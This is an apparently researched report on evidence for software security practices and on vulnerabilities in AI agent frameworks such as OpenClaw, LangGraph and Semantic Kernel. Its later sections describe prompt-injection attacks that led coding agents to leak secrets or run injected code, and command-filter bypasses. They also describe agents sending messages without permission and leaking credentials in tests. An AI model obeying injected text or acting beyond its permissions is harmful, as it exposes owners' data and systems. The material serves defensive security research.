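Scorecard, a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), inspects a project's repository and scores 18 checks from 0 to 10. The checks include whether someone other than the author approves each change, whether the project uses static analysis and whether it publishes a security policy. Scorecard averages the scores, weighting critical-risk checks at 10, high-risk at 7.5, medium-risk at 5 and low-risk at 2.5. It leaves a check out of the average if it finds no conclusive evidence, for instance because the project has no releases to sign.

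OpenSSF itself warns against reading much into the average score, since projects can reach the same score in many ways and the checks produce both false positives and false negatives. Scorecard gives credit for static analysis only if it recognises the tool, and 97% of the npm repositories that Zahan later studied scored zero on that check. Some of them probably used a tool that Scorecard doesn't recognise.

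*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* applied these scores to 2,422 packages from npm and PyPI, the main public registries for JavaScript and Python code. The average package had about two reported vulnerabilities, and each extra point on the overall score was associated with an additional half a vulnerability. The score explained only 4% of the variation in vulnerability counts. Three of four models based on the individual practices explained 9% to 12% of the variation, and the fourth did slightly worse than guessing the average for every package.

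Popularity is one likely reason, since the packages averaged 72 million downloads and 427 direct dependents. Timing is another, because Scorecard's scores for several practices reflected only the previous 90 days, while the vulnerabilities had accumulated over each package's whole life. A project that tightened its procedures after a series of vulnerability reports would therefore have both a high score and many vulnerabilities.

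The researchers had scores for almost 960,000 packages but kept only those with at least one reported vulnerability. If good practices mostly keep packages from ever having a vulnerability, their main benefit would not appear in this data. The result is a reason to distrust raw comparisons of scores and vulnerability reports, but it doesn't show that the practices fail.

Sonatype, which sells tools for managing open-source components, ran a larger analysis of 12,786 Java projects. In its model, code review and branch protection (rules that stop people changing the main copy of the code without checks) were useful for identifying vulnerable projects. However, a practice can be useful for this whether it is common or rare among vulnerable projects.

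### Matching npm repositories

Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, tried to fix these defects. They started with 2.1 million npm packages and kept those that had a GitHub repository, depended on at least one other package and had at least one package depending on them. They dropped repositories holding several packages, because those packages would all share one score. This left 172,999 repositories, and Scorecard produced scores for 146,951 of them.

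They also changed the outcome measure to count the known vulnerabilities still open in a package and in everything it depends on, rather than every vulnerability ever reported in the package. They measured two delays as well. The time to fix is how long a package keeps using a vulnerable version of a direct dependency after a fixed version comes out, and the time to update is how long it takes to adopt any new version of a direct dependency.

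The researchers used propensity score matching, which tries to imitate an experiment when nobody assigned the projects to groups. They split the repositories into high and low scorers, then fit a model that estimates the probability that a repository is a high scorer from its age, size, downloads, and numbers of contributors and dependencies. This probability is called the propensity score. They paired each high scorer with a low scorer that had almost the same propensity score and discarded repositories with no close partner. Finally, they checked that the paired groups were similar and compared their average outcomes.

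Suppose package A scores 4 and package B scores 1.5, but each is seven years old and has a dozen contributors and a million downloads a year. The model might give each a 40% chance of being a high scorer. If A has three open vulnerabilities and B has eight, the pair counts as five fewer vulnerabilities for the higher scorer.

Like any matched comparison, this one does not control for unmeasured differences. A package with a paid maintainer may well have both a better score and fewer open vulnerabilities than one maintained at weekends, but the data do not include who gets paid. Zahan lists organisational policies, economic incentives and developers' motivations among the factors the study could not measure. The data also all come from a single point in time, so they cannot show whether a project adopted its practices before its vulnerabilities fell.

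### The results changed between versions

The first version of the paper, from April 2025, reported modest results. After matching, high scorers had 1.9 fewer open vulnerabilities. Across all repositories, the average was 16.4 and the median was 1. High scorers also took 74.7 days longer to fix vulnerable dependencies. Zahan's dissertation, from later that year, contains a revised analysis with quite different figures.

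| | First version | Dissertation |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 146,951 | 145,817 |
| High scorers | Above the median | Top quarter (3 or more out of 10) |
| Characteristics matched | Five | Six, adding time since the last code change |
| Open vulnerabilities | −1.9 | −5.2 |
| Time to fix vulnerable dependencies | +74.7 days | −216.8 days |
| Time to update dependencies | −0.5 | −52.3 days |

The first version also contained an error of interpretation. Alongside the matching, Zahan and Williams fit a regression for vulnerability counts and got a coefficient of −1.4 for the score. They read this as 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities for each extra point. But the model uses a log link, which means that it predicts the logarithm of the expected count. Adding a point to the score therefore adds −1.4 to the logarithm, and so multiplies the count by e to the power −1.4, or about 0.25. A package with an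 expected 16 open vulnerabilities would drop to 4, a fall of 12, while one with an expected 2 would drop to 0.5. (The model also has a separate part for packages with none, which this multiplication doesn't cover.)

A 75% fall per point would be a very large effect, and the revision found a much smaller one. Zahan found that this type of model did not produce stable estimates, replaced it with a simpler one, and correctly converted the new coefficients to percentage changes. The coefficients were −0.20 for all repositories and −0.26 for the matched ones, or about 18% and 23% fewer open vulnerabilities per point.

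It's also unclear whether the first matched estimates, −1.9 and −0.5, are in vulnerabilities and days. Zahan and Williams say they took logarithms of the vulnerability counts and update times when preparing the data, then used raw values in the regressions. They don't specify which they used for matching.

The reversal in time to fix is a more serious problem. High scorers went from about 75 days slower to about 217 days faster after several parts of the analysis changed at once, so it is hard to tell which change was responsible. Zahan tried splitting the repositories at the median, the top third and the top quarter, but gives results only for the top quarter, chosen for its sharper contrast. The 95% confidence interval, from 193 to 242 days faster, is narrow because it reflects only the chance involved in sampling, whereas changing the analysis moved the estimate by more than 290 days.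 Time to fix was also available for only 15% of the packages, since the others had no vulnerable dependency with a fix to install.

### The score contains part of the outcome

The result on open vulnerabilities is more credible because it has the same direction in both versions. However, one of Scorecard's 18 checks, with a weight of 7.5, is whether the project has unfixed vulnerabilities, so having many of them is enough to lower a repository's score. Zahan left this check out when testing individual practices because it duplicates the outcome, but does not describe removing it from the overall score.

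Known vulnerabilities can change a project's Scorecard score substantially. For example, a repository might have a licence and no binary files (compiled programs that reviewers can't read) but fail every other check on its practices. If it has no automated workflows or releases, Scorecard leaves the checks on those out of the average. OpenSSF's weekly scan also omits three resource-intensive checks, so the remaining checks have a total weight of 57.5. With no known vulnerabilities, the repository earns full marks on checks weighing 17.5 and scores 3.0. With ten or more, it scores 1.7. The dissertation's high-scoring group starts at 3, so vulnerabilities alone can determine which group this project is in. Some of the 5.2 difference must come from the score counting vulnerabilities, but only a reanalysis without the vulnerabilities check could show how much.

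The median repository scored 2.0 out of 10, and a score of 3 was enough for the top quarter. Scorecard found no security policy in 93% of the repositories and no branch protection in 86%. The comparison is therefore between projects with few visible practices and projects with slightly more, so it provides little evidence about the effect of an organisation adopting a whole lifecycle program.

The study mostly measures whether higher-scoring projects keep their dependencies up to date, not how securely their developers write code. According to earlier research that Zahan cites, only 0.1% of npm packages have reported vulnerabilities of their own. Most of the open vulnerabilities in the study are therefore likely to be in the projects' dependencies, and a project removes them by installing newer versions.

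Even for that purpose, the benefit varied by type of repository. High scorers had 11.0 fewer open vulnerabilities than low scorers among the oldest repositories and 9.8 fewer among those with a middling number of dependencies, the two largest differences. Among small, rarely downloaded or inactive repositories, high scorers took between 146 and 212 days longer than low scorers to update their dependencies. Zahan's table gives only the third of repositories with the strongest effect for each characteristic, so it doesn't show how weak the effect was in the other two thirds.

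### Why code review pointed the wrong way

Zahan also compared repositories that scored above 5 on a practice with similar ones that didn't, one practice at a time. In both versions of the study, repositories with code review had more open vulnerabilities and took longer to fix and update their dependencies. In the dissertation, repositories with branch protection also had more open vulnerabilities, as did those with tools that update dependencies automatically.

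Zahan and Williams suggest that code review helps people detect more vulnerabilities, and they cite guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that a rise in reported vulnerabilities can be a sign of health. This explanation works well for flaws that a project finds in its own code, but it fits their outcome measure poorly. Most of the vulnerabilities they counted are in dependencies and already public, and reviewing changes to your own package doesn't add entries to a public list of flaws in someone else's. Better detection also doesn't explain why reviewed projects were slower to update.

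The extra work of code review could explain the delay. Zahan and Williams raise this possibility for security practices in general. If a second person has to approve every change, a dependency update waits until that person has time. Code review might therefore slow dependency updates while improving another kind of security work, and the study measured only the updates.

Another explanation is that the check reflects the type of project more than the quality of its reviews. Scorecard looks for approval by someone other than the person making the change, so a careful lone maintainer fails and a team whose reviewer approves everything unread passes. Projects with several active developers may be larger and more complicated in ways that matching on contributor numbers doesn't fully capture. The association with automatic update tools may be reverse causation, since maintainers with many outdated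 dependencies have the most reason to install one.

The result for licences is a good reason to suspect such hidden differences. After matching, repositories with a recognised licence had fewer open vulnerabilities and updated faster. But a licence is a legal text, so adding one can't repair a flaw, and Zahan agrees that the check has no inherent link to security. The most likely explanation is that careful maintainers add licences, and the same carefulness may account for some of the apparent benefits of other practices.

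These findings are therefore a poor reason to abandon code review, which experiments with known flaws test more directly. Zahan proposes following projects over time, recording when each adopts a practice and when its vulnerabilities appear and get fixed. Such a study could compare a project with its own past, so lasting traits such as a careful maintainer would matter less.

### Guides for AI and scores for agent frameworks

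Organisations that publish lifecycle guides have started to extend them to AI. NIST's SP 800-218A (2024) adds recommendations for developers of generative AI models to the agency's existing framework, such as protecting training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from tampering. It gives no measurements of whether following them reduces vulnerabilities. Kudriavtseva and Gadyatskaya found the same gap in the framework it extends. OWASP's AI Maturity Assessment builds on SAMM, so it also scores activity. Microsoft has extended the SDL to AI too, but its before-and-after counts for Windows, SQL Server and Office are all for conventional software.

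Scorecard can already score agent frameworks, since it runs on any public GitHub repository. The scores would reflect ordinary development practices, such as protecting the main branch and reviewing changes. No check covers what happens when the framework runs, so a framework could pass every check and still execute any shell command that a model produces after reading a stranger's email.

The npm findings also transfer only in part. Zahan's sample excluded Python packages and repositories holding several packages, and LangChain is mainly a Python project with several packages in one repository. The benefits were largest in old repositories, whereas most agent frameworks are only a few years old. The finding about dependencies is probably the most relevant. A framework that connects a model to many outside services usually relies on many other packages, and its maintainers have to install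 fixes for them, as npm package maintainers do.

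## Is it cheaper to fix security flaws early?

Supporters of lifecycle security programs also argue that the programs save money. A program finds flaws during design and coding instead of after release, so if a late fix costs many times as much as an early one, the program can pay for itself even if it prevents few flaws. The most quoted figure is that a flaw costs up to 100 times more to fix after release than at design.

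It is plausible that fixing flaws early is cheaper, because a wrong assumption made during design spreads into the code, tests and manuals built on it, and a late correction means changing all of them. The figure is much less well supported.

### Where the ratios come from

The best-known version of the claim that early fixes are cheaper appears in Roger Pressman's textbook *Software Engineering: A Practitioner's Approach*. The textbook puts the cost of correcting an error at 1 unit during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing, and 60 to 100 after release. Pressman's source is a set of 1981 course notes from the IBM Systems Sciences Institute, which was a training operation, not a research group. The project data behind the notes, if any exist, can't be newer than 1981.

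Later writers presented the course notes as an IBM finding. Synopsys, which sold security testing tools, wrote that the institute had "reported" the ratios and that the cost of a fix rises exponentially. In the blog post *Why I don’t Myth the Old Days* (2023), a security practitioner argues that critics of the figure overlook how different software development was when Pressman cited it. That is a fair defence of Pressman, but the same difference is a reason not to use the figure now.

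Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) is a better source because it drew on real projects at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies. Boehm's cost curve for large projects rises about a hundredfold before the software is delivered, while the curve for small projects is flatter. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) found that nearly every later citation led back to this book or to related work by Boehm. The original data points are not available, and for two of the four companies it is unclear whether "cost" meant effort or money. Menzies and colleagues also checked a NASA paper that listed nine sources for the effect. Only Boehm's book had real project data, and four of the nine came from fictitious examples.

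Other evidence is mixed. For some non-critical defects at NASA's Johnson Space Center, a fix took 1.2 hours early in a project and 1.5 hours late. Experts from IBM and Toshiba reported late-to-early ratios of 117 and 137 for large projects, but without raw data. A table compiled by Berry, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, includes two more recent studies of requirements errors. In one, the cost of a fix had risen by a factor of 6.7 by the testing stage, and in the other it rose by a factor of 24 on average. Late fixes seem to cost more in some projects, but the difference varies too much for any single ratio to be usable.

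### A test on 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues tested the claim on commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute in which developers log their working time in minutes and record the stages at which each defect arose and was removed. The researchers started with 47,376 defect records from 212 projects and dropped 41 projects that had too few defects. They calculated the time per defect by dividing the time a team spent on a review or test session, including the fixes, by the number of defects dealt with in that session.

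| Stage at which the team removed the defect | Coding defects | Design defects | Requirements defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest review | 10 min | 11 min | 13 min |
| Unit test (of one piece of code) | 12 min | 11 min | 10 min |
| Integration test (pieces combined) | 14 min | 17 min | 33 min |
| System test | 13 min | 13 min | 24 min |
| Acceptance test (with users) | 16 min | 14 min | – |

These are medians, and none of the increases in the table passed the researchers' statistical tests. The only increase that passed was for defects from the planning stage, which took 8 minutes to remove in a requirements review and 24 minutes in unit testing.

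However, a rise counted only if it was significant at the 99% level and more than a small effect, and the times varied enormously. Requirements defects took more than twice as long to fix in integration testing as in the first review, and even that didn't meet the criteria. Medians also hide the rare defects that take days to fix, which can account for much of a project's total repair effort. The study is strong evidence against a hundredfold rise before delivery in projects like these, but it doesn't rule out a twofold or threefold rise.

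The study is weaker evidence about security, because the researchers did not separate security flaws from other defects or account for severity, and about a quarter of the fixes were changes to documentation. The data also stop before delivery, whereas the security industry's claim is mainly about what happens afterwards. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies found most of the rise in cost before delivery, so finding no such rise in that period casts doubt on the rest of the curve. That is a good argument against Boehm's curve, but a vulnerability in released software also creates kinds of work that don't exist before release.

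### What it takes to fix a vulnerability

At SAP, fixing a security flaw takes the same technical steps before and after release but involves far more people afterwards, according to *Time for Addressing Software Security Issues* (Ben Othmane, Chehrazi and colleagues, 2016). Before release, the development team usually finds and fixes the flaw. After release, a case manager decides whether the report describes a real vulnerability. The developers, often with a separate maintenance team, then write a fix and adapt it to every older version that SAP still supports. Another team tests the result, and the response team checks the notice to customers.

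This is a good reason to expect a late fix to take more labour, but the study can't give a ratio because it measured calendar days from report to closure. A ten-minute fix that waits three months counts as three months. In about five years of SAP's records, the researchers found that the component, project, team and how close a release was predicted the delay better than the type of flaw did. This ranking is less certain than it looks because SAP has about 2,300 components, and a factor with so many possible values can seem important by fitting the quirks of individual records.

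Still, other research also suggests that organisation affects how hard flaws are to fix. In interviews for *Factors Impacting the Effort Required to Fix Security Vulnerabilities* (ben Othmane, Chehrazi and colleagues), 12 SAP security experts named 65 factors that affect this effort, including communication between teams and the quality of documentation. *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (Kholoosi, Le and Babar, 2026) reviewed 57 studies of practitioners and found that confusion about who was responsible and a lack of time and expertise were among the most persistent obstacles.

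Daniel Cornell of the Denim Group, a security consultancy, measured labour directly. In 14 applications, the average fix took 9.6 minutes for stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in a page that other users load. It took 97.5 minutes for SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command. Those times cover only programming, which Cornell found made up a third of the total time in 15 repair projects, according to Dark Reading's *Fixing Vulnerabilities On A Shoestring* (2012). If that share holds for both flaws, the full repairs take about half an hour and about five hours, respectively. This tenfold gap between two types of flaw, both repaired in existing software, is larger than any gap between stages in the 171 projects.

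The ratios also omit the cost of finding flaws early. *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, a post on the blog of the programmers' association ACCU, notes that early detection sometimes costs more, since people who won't read a requirements document may be willing to try out running software. A lifecycle program adds reviews, training and threat modelling to every project, including those with few flaws to find. The small security teams in the BSIMM data make this work look cheap, but their headcount excludes the hours developers spend on security requirements, which are probably the larger cost.

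### Who pays for a late fix

The ratios usually treat the cost of a late flaw as a single figure, although the vendor and its customers pay different parts of it. The vendor pays to investigate the flaw, fix it and publish an advisory. Customers pay to install the patch and check that nothing broke, and they bear most of the loss if an attacker gets in first. Kholoosi and colleagues cite a May 2025 attack on Cetus, a cryptocurrency trading protocol, in which attackers exploited a rounding bug in a shared library to take an estimated $223 million within minutes. Correcting the arithmetic would have cost very little by comparison, before or after release.

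Whether it is cheaper to fix flaws early can depend on whose costs are counted. In an invented example, a vendor with 1,000 customers is considering a security review before release. Three people would spend two weeks on the review, 240 hours in total, and would find four flaws. Each flaw takes the vendor 5 hours to fix before release and 50 hours afterwards, a ratio of ten to one. Without the review, outsiders would report all four flaws after release, and each customer would spend half an hour installing each patch. Everyone's time costs $100 an hour.

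| | Review before release | Wait for reports |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor: finding the flaws | $24,000 | $0 |
| Vendor: fixing them | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| **Vendor's total** | **$26,000** | **$20,000** |
| Customers: installing patches | $0 | $200,000 |
| **Everyone's total** | **$26,000** | **$220,000** |

The vendor saves $6,000 by waiting, even though each late fix costs ten times as much. The review would pay for itself only if a late fix cost more than 13 times as much as an early one. When customers' time is included, the review is much cheaper overall, even without a breach. With fewer than 30 customers, though, waiting would be cheaper overall unless someone was attacked. The example also assumes that outsiders would find every flaw. A flaw that nobody ever finds costs nothing to leave in place, but the vendor can't know in advance which flaws will stay hidden.

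A vendor that considers only its own budget may skip a review that would be worthwhile if customers' costs were also counted. The US plan to make software companies liable for insecure products would shift some of those costs to the vendor.

Some of the customers are software makers themselves. Dashevskyi, Brucker and Massacci (2016), in *On the Security Cost of Using a Free and Open Source Component*, modelled how SAP's effort grows when many of its products share an open-source component. If each product team repairs its own copy, they assume that effort is proportional to the number of vulnerabilities times the number of products. If a central team makes one fix and distributes it, they assume that effort grows with the logarithm of that number. For a component with ten vulnerabilities, going from 5 products to 100 multiplies the effort by 20 in the first case and by about 1.8 in the second.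 They had to assume these formulas because SAP couldn't track hours for individual vulnerabilities. Companies that build on an open-source agent framework are mostly in the first case, since each has to upgrade its own agents.

### Weekly releases and code written by AI

Frequent releases make late fixes cheaper for the vendor. Menzies and colleagues suggest this as one reason why delay may raise the cost of a fix less than it once did, citing Facebook, which could send out a new version of its entire program in 30 minutes every day. A framework that releases weekly and supports only its latest version has no older versions to repair.

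Whether users save anything depends on who installs the update. If the framework runs as a hosted service, the provider updates it for everyone, so the $200,000 for patching in the example disappears and only the risk of a breach before the fix remains. If users install the framework themselves, they have to take each update and check that their agents still behave properly, which could easily take longer than half an hour. Many users also install patches late or never, so their copies can stay vulnerable even when the fix is released quickly.

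AI can now write many fixes, but programming is only part of the labour. If it is a third of the total, as Cornell found, even instant programming would leave two-thirds of the work unless AI also took over investigation, testing and coordination.

AI also affects code review, one of the main chances to catch a coding flaw early. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. By April 2026 output per active developer had risen 2.09-fold, and AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. The researchers compared developers before and after they started using AI with colleagues whose use hadn't changed. In their main estimate, AI adoption raised output about 1.5-fold.

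The total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes with no human review therefore rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total number of changes also grew much larger, roughly nine times as many went without review by another person. These are simple trends at one company, without a comparison group.

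The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, but that is weak evidence about security. Developers revert a change when something visibly breaks, and software with a vulnerability usually works normally until someone attacks it. He et al. did not measure vulnerabilities, and they say they can't rule out harm to quality.

Automated review could still strengthen the financial case for fixing flaws early. In the example, the vendor loses money on the review because finding the flaws takes 240 hours. If AI tools cut that to 120 hours and still found all four, the vendor would spend $14,000 instead of $20,000, and the review would pay for itself even without counting any benefit to customers. Outsiders have the same tools, so flaws that once stayed hidden are now more likely to be found after release, which makes waiting more expensive. Both effects depend on how many real vulnerabilities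 automated reviewers catch, and the 84% figure measures only how often the company used them.

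## What security flaws occur in agent frameworks?

Practices developed for conventional software can help agent frameworks only if the frameworks have conventional flaws. Most of the flaws that researchers reported in 2026 were conventional, such as weak checks on who sent a message, or saved data that could run code when a program loaded it. Fewer reports concern flaws that exist only because a language model chooses the action, partly because vulnerability reporting is badly suited to recording them.

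### The 470 OpenClaw advisories

OpenClaw is an open-source agent framework that runs on its owner's computer. The owner sends it requests through messaging apps such as Telegram or Slack, and it can run shell commands, edit files and operate a web browser. It gained more than 200,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub within weeks of its relaunch in January 2026, before it had a mature process for handling vulnerability reports. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies the 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April.

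They sorted the advisories by the component that contained the flaw and by the attacker's technique. To find the cause of selected flaws, they also compared the code before and after the fix. The advisories came in three waves: 73 from a coordinated audit up to 16 February, 150 in the rest of that month, and 247 from March to mid-April.

| Component | What it does | Share in February (190 advisories) | Share in April (470 advisories) |
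|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Passes messages between the other components | 21.1% | 25.7% |
| Message channels | Receive requests from 15 messaging platforms | 18.4% | 25.3% |
| Command policy | Decides which shell commands may run | 24.2% | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | Carries out the model's tool calls | 21.1% | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | Isolates the agent from the rest of the computer | 8.9% | 8.3% |
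| Plugins and skills | Add outside code and instructions | 3.7% | 6.0% |
| Model context | Holds the text that the model reads | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Three other components | Operating system, model provider, messages between agents | 0% | 1.3% |

The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high. Every other component connects to it, so an attacker who controls the gateway can reach all of them.

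These shares depend heavily on who was looking and where, so the table is a better guide to what people have found than to where the remaining flaws are. People filed about 4 advisories a day in the first wave, 12 a day in the second and 5 a day in the third. As with Chrome's CVE count, the jump mostly reflects more searching. The ranking of components was also unstable. Command policy had 24% of the advisories in the February snapshot but only 11% of the 280 that followed. Researchers may have moved on to other components or already found the easiest flaws in that one.

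### Why similar flaws kept appearing

Many of the flaws had the same few causes. One was that OpenClaw had no single place where it decided whom to trust. Each messaging platform had its own adapter, which checked senders in its own way. In the February data, 13 advisories described the same mistake in different adapters. The adapter checked senders against the owner's list of people who may give the agent orders, but it matched them by display name or username, which users can change, instead of by the permanent ID that the platform assigns. Anyone who took a listed person's name could give the agent orders.

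OpenClaw's test suite checked that matching by username worked for Telegram. When the developers fixed the flaw, they reversed the test, which now passes only if OpenClaw blocks a message matched by username. Ordinary testing had preserved the flaw because the developers had tested for the wrong requirement. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a shared identity check, written and audited once, would have prevented all 13 cases. That is plausible, since the fixes they examined for Telegram and Nextcloud Talk mainly removed the code that accepted names.

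OpenClaw's command policy had a different problem because it relied on the text of commands. The owner can approve certain shell commands, and the framework analyses the text of each new command to decide whether that approval covers it. The shell then interprets the same text by more complicated rules, so a command can pass the check and then do something the owner didn't approve. The developers fixed three such mismatches as separate bugs between 22 and 24 February, and one fix needed a new module.

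Other agents have the same weakness. According to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026), the security company Adversa AI examined 11 popular coding and computer-use agents and found ways past the command filters of 10. Only Continue blocked every bypass the company tried. The sample is small, but ten failures suggest that the design is more at fault than the individual developers.

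Some of the worst results came from combinations of flaws. Three OpenClaw flaws, each rated moderate or high, together let an attacker go from a model's tool call to running commands on the owner's computer. The framework accepted a network address from a tool call and could send its access credential there. Anyone with that credential could change which commands needed approval. Each component relied on another to be trustworthy, so a reviewer who looked at only one could easily have judged its behaviour acceptable.

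OpenClaw runs some tools inside Docker, which isolates programs from the rest of a computer, but it passed settings to Docker without checking them. Anyone who could influence those settings could switch the isolation off. The fix added the missing layer of checks, adding 691 lines of code and removing 6. The developers had in effect left the design of the container boundary until after release.

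### Why 2.3% does not measure prompt injection

Only 11 of the 470 advisories (2.3%) concern the model's context, where prompt injection takes effect, but this does not mean that prompt injection is rare.

An advisory normally describes a flaw that developers can fix in code and names the version that contains the fix. Prompt injection has no such fix. According to an article from O'Reilly, the technology publisher, it is a structural property of language models that future models will not lose. The OpenClaw advisories on prompt injection describe particular routes into the prompt that developers can close, such as channel descriptions and log headers that the framework copied in without treating them as untrusted. But an agent that handles email has to read email, so that route has to stay open, and nobody files an advisory for it.

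The classification also records where the flawed code was, not how the attacker got in. In the three-flaw combination described above, a prompt injection could supply the tool call that starts the attack, yet all three flaws are classified under other components. Prompt injection therefore makes an unknown share of the flaws in the other 459 advisories more dangerous.

Companies may never publish an advisory for a prompt injection, even when they pay the researcher who reported it. *The Runtime Is the Bug* (morphic, 2026) recounts research by Aonan Guan on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Malicious text in material stored on GitHub could make the agents reveal secrets in their own output. Anthropic paid Guan $100, GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed sum. When The Next Web reported the findings in April 2026, none had an advisory or a CVE identifier, so a count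 of advisories would have missed them.

Academic researchers have concentrated instead on attacks through the model's input. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that 66% dealt with prompt injection and other ways of manipulating input, while four papers (4.7%) dealt with tool misuse, code injection and sandbox escapes. Like the OpenClaw shares, these shares don't measure how often attacks happen. Academics can study prompt injection with only access to a model, whereas bug hunters get credit for flaws that a developer can confirm and fix.

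The mix of flaws is different again in reports from users and developers. For *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw from January to July 2026 and 358 GitHub issues labelled as security-related. Two language models filtered the posts, then human annotators reviewed the remaining posts and the issues, keeping 162 posts and 180 issues. They gave these reports 521 labels from a standard catalogue of software weaknesses.

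| Type of weakness | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| Access, such as missing authentication or excessive permissions | 35.3% |
| Exposure of sensitive data | 18.4% |
| Injection, including prompt injection and unchecked input | 16.7% |
| Execution of untrusted code, such as malicious skills | 11.7% |
| Badly protected passwords and keys | 6.7% |
| Network exposure | 4.2% |
| Uncontrolled use of resources | 3.5% |
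| Missing logs, alerts or approvals | 3.5% |

The injection share is larger here, but it includes ordinary failures to check input, so it doesn't isolate prompt injection either. Akhond and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could exploit any of the reported weaknesses. They may also have missed many relevant posts. They checked 200 of the posts that both models had rejected and found none that were relevant, but up to about 1.5% of all such posts could still be relevant. With some 24,000 rejected posts, that would be about 360, more than twice the number they kept.

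The posts include problems that no advisory would cover. One user's agent got stuck repeating a failed task overnight and used about 2 million tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) in six hours. Another user said OpenClaw had sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Neither user mentioned an attacker.

### Flaws in other frameworks

Frameworks from larger companies have had similar flaws. At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August 2026, Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal of the security company Check Point presented 11 vulnerabilities in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's Agent Development Kit. *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework* (Callahan, 2026) lists several long-known kinds of flaw among them, including path traversal and unsafe deserialisation. In path traversal, an attacker supplies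 a file name that leads outside the folder where a program should stay. In unsafe deserialisation, a program rebuilds objects from saved data in a way that lets the data run code.

According to morphic, Tal said that most of the flaws did not belong to a new class. This is evidence that all six frameworks contain old kinds of flaws, but not that those kinds are the most common, because two researchers chose what to look for. They called their talk "No Tools Required" because they were interested in the frameworks' own code.

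Porat (2026), in *From SQLi to RCE*, gives a first-hand account of the LangGraph flaws. LangGraph has more than 50 million downloads a month, and it saves an agent's state in a database so that the agent can resume later. Its search function for the SQLite database was open to SQL injection through the user's search filter. Without involving the model, an attacker could use this flaw to make the database return a fake saved state, then run commands on the server when LangGraph rebuilt that state.

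The attack worked only on servers where a team hosted LangGraph itself with the SQLite database and let users supply the search filter. LangChain's managed service uses a different database and was not vulnerable. The Hacker News (2026) gives the deserialisation flaw a severity score of 6.8 out of 10, which is modest for a flaw that can let an attacker take control of a server. To exploit it, an attacker must first be able to alter saved data, which the SQL injection made possible. Severity scores are assigned to flaws one at a time, so a team that fixes only the highest-scoring ones could leave one of the flaws in such a combination unfixed.

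Microsoft (2026) describes two flaws in its own open-source framework, Semantic Kernel, that an attacker could reach through prompt injection. The researchers demonstrated one of them on a hotel-search agent they had built for the purpose. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model supplied "Paris" as the city, and the framework inserted that word into a short piece of code and ran it. A manipulated model could supply code instead of a city. The developers had expected this and blocked a list of dangerous terms, but the list was incomplete. OpenClaw's command policy had the same weakness, since it also judged code by its text. The official record, MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), classifies the flaw as code injection and gives it the maximum severity score of 10. The repaired version accepts only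 a short list of safe operations.

The other Semantic Kernel flaw involved a function that copies files to the host computer from the isolated environment where the framework runs generated code. A developer had accidentally marked this function as a tool that the model could call, so a manipulated model could choose what to copy and where to put it. In a conventional library, only the application's own code would call such a function, and the missing destination check would matter much less. Microsoft stopped the attack by removing the mark and also added a check on the destination.

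Two of Check Point's findings also show how much the surrounding product matters. Google's kit included a development assistant that required no login, and one of the kit's deployment commands published it to the cloud. Callahan reports that Google at first refused to call this a bug, then partially fixed it. In Microsoft Agent Framework, one user could plant text that ended up in saved session data and ran code when another user returned to an earlier point in the session. Microsoft fixed this before the framework was generally available, so there is no evidence that it put many users at risk.

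The tools that agents connect to also have flaws. *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026) reports 253 verified vulnerabilities across 118 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. That is about two per affected server, but these counts don't show what share of all such servers have flaws.

### Tests of running agents

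Advisories describe faults in code, so researchers have to run an agent to find out whether it will carry out harmful actions. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw and five products based on it, from Chinese companies including Tencent and Moonshot AI. They wrote 205 test cases in 13 categories, which follow an attack from gathering information to stealing data or disrupting a business, and measured how often each attack succeeded.

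Every system failed a substantial share of the tests. Attacks that gathered information, such as listing a computer's accounts or probing its network, succeeded more than 65% of the time on average. Tencent's QClaw leaked credentials in 86% of the relevant tests and other data in 80%. The information-gathering result is the hardest to interpret because an administrator may have good reasons to make the same requests, so an agent that complies is not necessarily insecure.

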